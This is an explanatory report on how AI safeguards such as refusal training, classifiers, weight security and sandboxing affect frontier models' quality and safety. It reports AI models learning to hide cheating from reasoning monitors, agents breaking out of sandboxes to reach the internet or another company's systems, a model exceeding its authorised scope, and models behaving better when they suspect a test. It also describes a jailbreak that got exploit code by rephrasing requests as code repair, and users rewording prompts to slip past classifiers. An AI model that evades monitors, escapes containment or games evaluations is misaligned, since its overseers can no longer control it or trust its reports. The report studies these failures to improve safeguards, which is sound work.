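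Such notices don't work for limits that a developer trains into the weights, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because those limits can take effect without a classifier flagging the request or a second model answering it. The developer can still list the affected skills in advance and publish how much performance on them fell, so that users know which tasks to take elsewhere.

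## Testing whether safeguards weaken the model's own safety

Training a safeguard into a model's weights can change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. Safeguards outside the weights can also do damage, for example by handing a conversation to a fallback model that is easier to trick. Researchers have studied refusal training, techniques that deliberately weaken a model, and training that affects a model's written reasoning. Very little of their evidence comes from comparing a frontier model with and without a single safeguard, so most of it shows what to test for but not how large the damage is.

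### Refusal training and the "safety tax"

Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the model's other skills, so teaching it to refuse some requests can make it worse at algebra. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

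*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives a precise definition. If θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards, and J for the model's score on reasoning tasks, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

A negative Δ is the tax. For example, if a model's score falls from 70 to 66, the tax is 4 points. Because scores are noisy, about half of all tests would show some tax even if the training had no effect. A tester therefore also needs a non-inferiority margin.

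The term comes from Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025), which trained a model in two stages. Reasoning training first made the model better at reasoning but less safe. Safety training then restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more. This suggests a tradeoff, but two datasets can't establish that every gain in safety reduces a model's abilities. The datasets may also have differed in other ways, such as how much reasoning their examples contained.

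The safety tax is a loss of quality, but it could also reduce safety if the model needs its reasoning to recognize a disguised request. Researchers at Huawei compared 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to reasoning and self-reflection. However, two of the three came from OpenAI, so that company's training may explain the result just as well.

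Later work has mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts. One project took safety examples from an existing reasoning model and kept only the good ones, another froze the weights that matter most for reasoning, and a third found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. The survey describes an earlier study of ordinary language models, in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy in that study was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. According to the survey, these methods help, but a slight loss remains.

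*SAVeR²* aims for no loss at all. Its method first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that pass automatic checks. Selecting for difficulty probably matters because the model writes several answers to each prompt and the training favours those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all the scores are identical. If it already passes a prompt 99% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will pass about 92% of the time (0.99⁸).

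The survey defines the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, so the definition assumes that the tax is unavoidable. The experiments support a weaker claim, that crude safety training often reduces reasoning ability somewhat and more careful training reduces it less. Even this claim may not hold for frontier models, because Huang and colleagues added safety training to a finished reasoning model, whereas a frontier developer can mix safety and reasoning training throughout.

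Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, which threatens safety more directly. Several studies have found that training a model to reason can erode its refusals, and the Huawei researchers warn that later training, or training one model on another's outputs, may steadily weaken safety. A developer who keeps training a model after adding refusals can't assume that they will survive.

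### Side effects of weakening a model on purpose

Anthropic intended its hidden safeguard to make Fable 5 worse only at developing frontier models, but dropped it in June after critics objected to its secrecy. In the original system card, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic predicted "minimal behavioral impact on the model except to limit its effectiveness" at that work. A footnote in section 2.4.3.1 of that card covered the alignment of models with these safeguards (roughly, whether they still behaved as Anthropic intended). Anthropic deleted the footnote two days later as "no longer relevant". The changelog gives only the footnote's subject, so readers of the current card can't learn what Anthropic had concluded about the weakened versions.

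The footnote was in the card's assessment of whether Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. thezvi noticed the tension between that worry and the new restrictions. If Claude had returned a customer's training code with a subtle fault, an auditor would have had to work out whether the model had misbehaved or the safeguard had worked as intended. Deleting the footnote was reasonable for a card that describes the current product, but other developers considering the same techniques lost evidence they could have used.

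Early versions of the safeguards had at least one side effect, which Anthropic called "answer thrashing", in which a model switches back and forth between answers. Anthropic treated this as apparent distress and reported it under model welfare. By Anthropic's own measures, the released version didn't increase apparent distress. Answer thrashing was a change in behaviour beyond the intended loss of skill, and a test of skill alone could easily have missed it.

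Research on "emergent misalignment" gives a more general reason to look for side effects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give more harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training only a small part of a model can be enough to cause this effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment that altered a single component in one of a model's 48 layers, using a small add-on called an adapter. After training on bad advice about sport, medicine or finance, the model gave misaligned answers 9.5%, 16% and 21.5% of the time, respectively. Over 99.5% of its answers were still coherent, so a basic quality check would not have detected the misalignment.

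Steering vectors can have similar effects. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* fitted a vector that made a model produce one piece of harmful code. Adding the same vector while the model answered unrelated questions made harmful answers more likely. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* extracted vectors from fine-tuned adapters and found that they reproduced only part of the adapters' effect. A developer who has tested either steering or fine-tuning therefore still has to test the other.

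Adapters and steering vectors were also on Anthropic's list of methods for the hidden safeguard. The comparison is limited because the researchers were pushing their models towards harmful answers, while Anthropic wanted less useful ones. Still, an answer with a deliberate, unannounced weakness is more like insecure code than a polite refusal is. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguard damaged Fable's honesty, but a good reason to test whether it did.

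An ordinary audit would be a poor check because the safeguard would rarely switch on. Anthropic expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic, so it would have switched on about once in 2,900 typical conversations. The tester should force the intervention on for every conversation, including those about cooking or medicine, and compare the results with the same conversations without it. If broad side effects appear, the developer can then check whether the classifier limits them to few enough users.

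When a developer trains limits into the main weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, no classifier restricts where those limits apply, so any side effect reaches every user.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed such a plan. Cheating fell at first, but with enough training the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

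A classifier that only blocks requests or answers doesn't put this pressure on the model. The danger arises when a developer uses the classifier's verdicts as a training reward, or when the graders that score answers in training can also see the reasoning. Developers can hide the reasoning from the graders, but this may not fully remove the danger. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding innocent-looking answers could also make the reasoning look more innocent.

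The precaution can also fail by accident. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to training pressure in a small fraction of episodes, as had happened with some earlier models. It also described the model's reasoning as denser and more full of jargon than its predecessors'. Anthropic hasn't attributed this change to the errors, and nobody could confirm a link without training the model again. Fable's classifiers are unlikely to be the cause because they are separate from the model's weights.

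The UK's AI Security Institute expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. In its tests, as Anthropic reported them, the model completed harmful side tasks more than 60% of the time, with a monitorability score below 60%. Anthropic was less worried. It found that Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of whether a model can do something forbidden without being caught. With optimised prompts or extra training, Mythos 5 came close to Mythos Preview's unaided performance. Both assessments could be right, because a model can be hard to monitor without being good at deliberately hiding what it does.

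To find out whether a safeguard has damaged monitorability, testers need a way to detect misbehaviour that doesn't rely on the monitor. For example, they can give the model tasks where a separate check of its actions reveals any cheating. Suppose the model cheats on 100 of 1,000 such tasks and the monitor catches 90 cases. After a round of safety training, it cheats on 60 and the monitor catches 15. Undetected cheating has risen from 10 cases to 45, even though the 40% fall in cheating and the 83% fall in flags both look like improvements.

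The monitor's false alarm rate should be the same in both tests, since a monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating. The tester should also try more than one monitor, including one that sees only actions, to learn whether the drop in detection comes from the model's reasoning or from a weak monitor.

### Safeguards that block safety research

Safety researchers write jailbreaks, train small models to misbehave and build tests of dangerous skills, so they make many of the requests that classifiers are meant to block. If a classifier blocks this work, the model behaves no worse, but people outside the company may take longer to find its faults.

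The evidence so far is anecdotal. thezvi couldn't get Fable to discuss its own system card, though Opus 4.8 "did a fine job". He also quotes a user who said Fable would help with interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) as long as he kept adding "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". Another had replaced every mention of red-teaming and adversaries in their notes with vaguer terms. thezvi presumes these people were mostly joking or guessing. If they weren't, a classifier that reacts to vocabulary slows honest researchers and makes their notes less clear, and anyone with bad intentions can avoid it by rewording their requests.

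Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 refused only 2.4% of requests for help with AI safety research, the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. That figure covers only the model's own refusals. Fable also uses classifiers, which can divert a researcher's request before the model can refuse it. Anthropic could show how often this happens by running the same requests through Fable and publishing the fallback rate.

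Falling back to Opus reduces the loss, as thezvi's experience shows. It helps least when the research is about Fable itself, because Opus's answers aren't evidence of how Fable behaves.

### Testing what users actually get

In its launch post, Anthropic argued that because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar." This is a sensible starting assumption, and a lighter audit of Fable with its safeguards on gave it some support. But the assumption is about the model's weights, and users interact with a system that also includes the safeguards.

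Anthropic tested safety in agentic work, where the model uses tools, only on Mythos 5, to avoid confusing the safeguards' interventions with the model's own responses. thezvi called this a methodological mistake, because people care about safety in practice. Showing that safeguards do no harm requires testing both without them, to learn what the training achieved, and with them, to learn what will happen to users.

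Anthropic did publish some honesty scores for both versions, along with the fallback model. Lower is better in every row.

| Failure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting flawed results uncritically | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Dishonest summaries of its own code | 3.7% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Lazy investigation that falls for a trap | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Confidently wrong answers without tools | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

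If Fable's safeguards do nothing except send some tasks to Opus, and those tasks are typical, its failure rate should be

Fable = (1 − w) × Mythos + w × Opus

where w is the share of tasks sent to Opus. Fable's score should then fall between the other two. On code summaries it does, but the formula gives w = (6.0 − 4.6) / (6.0 − 3.7), or about 61%, which is implausibly high for ordinary programming. On flawed results no value of w works, because both of the other models scored zero.

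The 2.1% failure rate is most likely due to chance. A single failure in 48 runs would produce it, and one failure is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from. Chance could hardly explain 21 failures in 1,000 runs against none for Mythos 5. In that case, the tester would have to look for a way that the combination could be worse than either model alone, such as mistakes when one model takes over from the other halfway through a task. Both cases give a rate of 2.1%, so developers should report the number of runs next to each percentage.

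Handovers between models need their own tests. When Fable diverts a request, Opus continues a conversation that another model began, and Fable may later pick up from what Opus wrote. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to a related result, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had written in the card that those tests started from sabotage already under way and that it didn't consider the result actively dangerous. A handover from Opus is much more benign than planted sabotage, but a model that tends to continue the work it is given may also continue another model's mistakes.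 Testers can check for this by forcing a switch at different points in the same task.

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is weaker than the main model, Mythos 5, on some safety tests and stronger on others. One such test measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5 and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. A biologist whose requests go to Opus therefore gets a model that may be twice as easy to hijack. But Opus refused more malicious requests in Claude Code, 95.24% compared with 90.25% for Mythos 5. A developer has to test both models to find these differences.

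Layers around the model can also improve safety. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API and 96% of the time in Claude's app, where the system prompt adds guidance. Opus 4.8 scored 61% through the API. thezvi objects that the policy behind these scores isn't always the best way to help someone, and thinks 96% compliance may be too high. Because the same model's scores differed by 38 points between the API and the app, safety scores need to be reported with the exact product tested.

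How much to retest after a change depends on what changed. New weights require rerunning every test, since training can erode behaviour that it never targeted. A new fallback model requires rerunning all diverted conversations and handovers. If only the classifier's threshold has changed, the tester can apply the new threshold to stored conversations and rerun those in which the classifier's decision differs. A new system prompt can alter any answer, so it should be retested as fully as new weights.

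### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. If the safeguard changes how often the model suspects a test, that change could distort all of these comparisons.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it treats as real and in 1% of those it treats as tests. Without the safeguard, it treats 20% of the test conversations as tests, so the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%. The safeguard adds a long warning to the system prompt, which makes the conversations look more artificial, and the model now treats 50% of them as tests. The measured rate falls to 2.5%, so the safeguard seems to have removed about a quarter of the misbehaviour, even though the model is as dangerous in real use as before.

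Counting how often each version mentions a test won't fully show how often it suspects one, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 didn't always put such thoughts into words. It also reasoned about graders during training more than earlier models had. Anthropic therefore used steering and fine-tuning to try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, and found only modest increases in misbehaviour. This is useful evidence that the model wasn't behaving well in the main tests just because it suspected it was being tested. But steering can change behaviour by itself, as the work on emergent misalignment shows, so a careful tester would also check whether random vectors of the same strength have a similar effect.

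More realistic tests avoid that problem. Anthropic ran part of its audit in real sandboxes and on its own codebases, which the model apparently could not easily distinguish from normal work. It also relied on evidence from internal use before release, which showed no frequent or new kinds of worrying behaviour. That is probably the most natural evidence available, although employees aren't typical customers and few would have been trying to misuse the model. For a safeguard already in service, a developer can sample real conversations from before and after a change and have the same reviewers grade both sets without knowing which is which.

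## Protecting weights and isolating models

Encrypting a model's weights, or requiring two people to approve access to them, does not change the weights. The model should therefore give the same answers, without the loss of quality that comes with classifiers and trained refusals. These measures mostly burden the developer, by taking up engineers' time and computing power and restricting what researchers can do with the model. Users may notice only that a model is released later or that faults take longer to fix.

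A model's answers can still change if the security work affects its training or the software that runs it. Cutting off internet access during training changes what the model trains on, and moving a model to more secure servers can introduce bugs.

### Guarding the weights

Anthropic introduced an early form of its current protections in May 2025. Its report *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls, which cover every stage of a theft from the first break-in to the removal of the weights. The company designed them mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

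Suppose such an attacker steals an engineer's password. Binary allowlisting lets a computer run only programs on an approved list, so the attacker can't install their own tools. Under two-party authorization, the engineer's account can't open the weights until a second person approves the request. This also protects against a dishonest employee, though not against two who cooperate or an approver who says yes out of habit. Anthropic's report on these measures also lists change-management rules, which make it harder for one person to alter a system unnoticed.

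An attacker who gets past these defenses still has to copy the weights to an outside machine. Egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. C# Corner's *AI Safety Level 3 Protections Activated for Claude Opus 4* explains that this works because weights are so large that copying them stands out from normal traffic. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, while a researcher could download a 5-megabyte table of results in five seconds.

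The same egress limit does little to protect a company's training methods, since a description of a valuable new method may fit on a few pages. For this reason, Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This will probably burden researchers more than the egress limit does, because it affects their everyday work.

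OpenAI uses similar controls. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company's framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and for several people to approve sensitive actions.

In 2025, Anthropic thought these protections were adequate for the threats it had in mind. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists theft of the weights as one way someone could get lasting help with a weapon, and describes it as unlikely given the safeguards. By June 2026, the company thought a determined state attacker had a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without safeguards, so controls aimed at criminals were no longer enough.

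Anthropic has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI tools were finding issues on a similar scale across the industry. The company is also replacing outside software with its own versions, which Claude helps to write. This prevents attacks through other people's code, but new software has bugs too, and a bug in the code that runs the model could make its answers worse.

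A developer can check for this with fairly little compute by sending the same text to the old and new servers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. If the weights and settings are the same, the probabilities should match apart from tiny rounding differences. A mismatch can reveal a fault that would otherwise take thousands of benchmark tasks to detect.

Security work also takes staff away from improving the model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By 30 November it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Many of these people would otherwise have been improving Claude, so the product may be worse than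 it could have been. Comparing Claude with and without the security measures can't detect this, because both versions would lack the improvements these people would have made.

### Isolating models during training

Weight security keeps intruders from accessing a model, and sandboxing limits which other systems the model can reach. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the previous month. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

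OpenAI responded by adding more layers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its post of 18 November 2026, describes its current approach. When a model in training writes a program, the program runs in a sandbox with few permissions. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a program that escapes the sandbox doesn't immediately reach the real computer. Network and cloud boundaries separate the virtual machine from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had said in August that breaking into one task or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

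A small configuration error can still let an isolated model reach the internet. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (roughly, "OpenAI reveals a close call with an out-of-control model"), a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting an error in the DNS settings. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and a lookup can carry information to an outside server even when ordinary web connections are blocked. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

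OpenAI then removed all live internet access from frontier training, according to Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These findings are good evidence that the testing was serious and that such barriers can fail in ways their designers didn't expect. OpenAI doesn't claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

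Training offline is the isolation measure most likely to affect quality. A developer can give the model saved web pages and simulated services to practise on, but these won't capture everything about the live web, where pages change and forms fail. The model might therefore become worse at web research. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with internet access and one without. This is expensive, and giving one model internet access would bring back the danger that offline training is meant to remove.

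Isolating models may also limit safety testing. OpenAI lets employees use a model with the internet and company systems only after it has passed tests of its behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. This order is sensible, but it means that staff first see how the model behaves on the live internet when it is already in use inside the company, so close monitoring matters more at that stage.

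### Monitoring, stopping and waiting

The monitoring that accompanies isolation uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If total compute is fixed, about a sixth of it (0.2 / 1.2) would go to monitoring, leaving less for research. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude traffic added only about 1%, but OpenAI's system has to do a harder task. Both systems start with simple detectors that read activations, but OpenAI's detectors pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine whole sequences of actions.

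Developers need to be able to stop an agent quickly because it can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so an agent could have kept going for about an hour. By November, EconoTimes reported, the system automatically paused any model that reached the internet, and a separate tool called Control Room could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

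Control Room also stops the output of frontier research models whenever the tool is unavailable. This prevents a model from running unsupervised during an outage, but a fault in the safety system then halts legitimate research too.

The largest drawback so far has been delay. After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. OpenAI said the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold in mid-August.

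Some of the delayed work was safety research, because researchers who study how a model misbehaves need to run it, often with tools. OpenAI limited the delay by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A developer considering a lockdown should count the safety experiments it postpones as well as the attacks it prevents. Outside evaluators can face similar limits on access.

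### When access controls hide a fault

Access controls can also make ordinary faults harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) says three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse between August and early September. Users started reporting problems in early August.

Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation of why the episode took so long to diagnose: privacy and security controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions", especially interactions that users haven't submitted as feedback. An engineer usually needs the exact request and response to reproduce a bug, and a complaint that Claude has become worse includes neither.

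The controls were only part of the reason for the delay. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the bugs appeared close together. Anthropic didn't say how much each obstacle contributed to the delay. But because the tests missed the problem, users' conversations became more valuable as evidence, and the engineers had trouble seeing them.

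Intermittent faults are easy to miss in an average. A bug that spoils 0.5% of answers would barely change a typical benchmark score, but at a million requests a day it would spoil 5,000.

These controls protected users' privacy, not the weights, and they didn't cause the bugs. Restricted clusters could create the same difficulty, though, if fewer engineers can inspect a running model. To fix this without dropping the controls, developers can let users attach a conversation to a complaint and give an engineer temporary, logged access to specific records once a colleague approves. It helps to set up this procedure before a fault appears, since engineers under pressure may otherwise lose days asking for permission or be tempted to bypass the controls.

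### Delaying a model instead of weakening it

A developer whose protections aren't ready can release a model with broad blocks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, or delay the release. A delay avoids giving users a degraded product but leaves them without the new model in the meantime.

In November, Anthropic disclosed delays at several stages of development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, argues that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its weight security and the model's alignment, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company will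 extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both measures, but says in the opening that the six-week delay applies to a public release. In the essay, the delay applies to pretraining.

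Weight security has to be ready before training because a thief can steal weights as soon as they exist, even if the developer never releases the model. Misuse classifiers only have to be ready when customers start using the model.

Pausing releases was a different choice from the one Anthropic made in June, when it preferred broad blocks. A rough calculation shows why it preferred them. If broad blocks remove the whole benefit of a new model from 5% of sessions and don't affect the rest, users lose as much from a six-week delay as from 120 weeks of blocking (6 / 0.05). A delay is therefore hard to justify if the only problem is too many false positives. It makes more sense if attackers can get past the classifiers, since blocking more harmless requests may not stop them. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, which suggests Anthropic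 was worried about the classifiers missing misuse.

OpenAI faced a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model may exceed its instructions even when the user is honest, so a classifier that looks for malicious users wouldn't solve this. OpenAI could have restricted the model's tools, but that would have removed much of the reason to use it. By 18 November, OpenAI had already given a risk rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an EconoTimes headline, so the shelving may have affected users less than it first appeared.

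| Developer | What it delayed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, by 18 August | Strengthening research environments and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | More time to meet safety standards |
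| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Weight security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the standard it wants |

Both companies say that waiting sets them back against competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Any developer that waits alone risks losing customers to one with weaker safeguards.

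Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A training run can also be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished code, and a company could later describe the delay as caution.

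There is some evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. A false statement in an S-1 would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing makes the delay credible, but it can't show that the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

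Anthropic's new 14-day rule is even harder to verify. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the model has been cleared for internal use. Much research could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities work, so verifying compliance would require a record of what each job used the model for and an independent reviewer to check it.

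## Repairing a safeguard after release

Sometimes a developer learns that a safeguard is weak only after customers depend on the model. The developer then has to repair it quickly, and a hurried repair can easily block more harmless work than necessary. In the most prominent case, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after launch, on US government orders, and brought it back on 1 July 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier.

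### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Broadly, they asked the model to repair code rather than attack anything, and it identified several vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

After hearing about the report, government officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, they complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough, because he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the US had never before used these powers to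 restrict an AI model.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable. Its older models stayed available, so for nearly three weeks the effect on Fable's users was equivalent to a fallback rate of 100%.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, presumably got approval first because Anthropic had already vetted its users. Identity checks for the public might have allowed a partial shutdown instead of a total one, but Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, worried that the dispute could make proof of citizenship a normal step in using software.

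### How serious the bypass was

The administration treated the bypass as a threat to national security, but little of its evidence is public. CNAS reports that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

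The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a good argument for the government's side. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily get past the safeguards, the public version is just as dangerous.

Anthropic replied that this bypass didn't reach the dangerous abilities. It called the finding a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks only a specific behaviour, and tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

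The comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could reveal. A reader commenting on thezvi's post pointed out that Fable had refused to give some information and then gave it when asked differently, so the same trick might also work on harder code, where Opus 4.8 would find nothing. A tester could settle this by collecting programs with flaws that weaker models miss, applying the technique to each one, and counting how many flaws Fable reveals. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it didn't publish such a test.

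Anthropic's description of the behaviour as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also doesn't quite fit its own rules. In a post after the redeployment, Anthropic listed what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Finding flaws that other models can already find counts as low-risk, while developing exploits is high-risk and should be blocked. By that list, most of what Amazon obtained was fairly harmless, but Fable shouldn't have written the exploit demonstration, however easy it was for other models.

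### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

Anthropic didn't say how many prompts it tested, or whether they included rewordings that the classifier hadn't seen in training. The second omission matters more, because a classifier should catch the technique it was trained on, but an attacker will try something slightly different.

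The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits the repair, which helps only where Fable would find something that Opus would miss. Opus could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable and write the same demonstration, so diverting Amazon's original requests to it might not have kept the information from anyone.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since its own department issued the export controls. But the praise covers the old safeguards as well, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them. Outsiders may never see the results. The Center for AI Safety relayed reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

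A later test by FAR.AI, a research group outside government, was also encouraging. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four models and reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within the scope of its testing. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to get one, if one existed. A narrow bypass like Amazon's could still exist.

Anthropic said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

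That figure determines how many harmless requests the classifier diverts for each attempt it stops. As an invented example, suppose programmers send Fable 10 million harmless coding requests a day, and 100 other requests use the reported technique. The new classifier stops 99 of the 100. If it also flags an extra 0.01% of the harmless requests, it diverts 1,000 of them a day, or about 10 for each attempt it stops. If it flags an extra 1%, it diverts 100,000 a day, or about 1,000 for each attempt it stops. Either increase would fit Anthropic's description.

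The missing figure also makes later improvements hard to interpret. If the July repair had raised cybersecurity interventions to two and a half times their June level, the 60% cut that Anthropic announced for Claude Code in September would only have returned them to the June level (2.5 × 0.4 = 1).

### Whether fixing flaws can be separated from finding them

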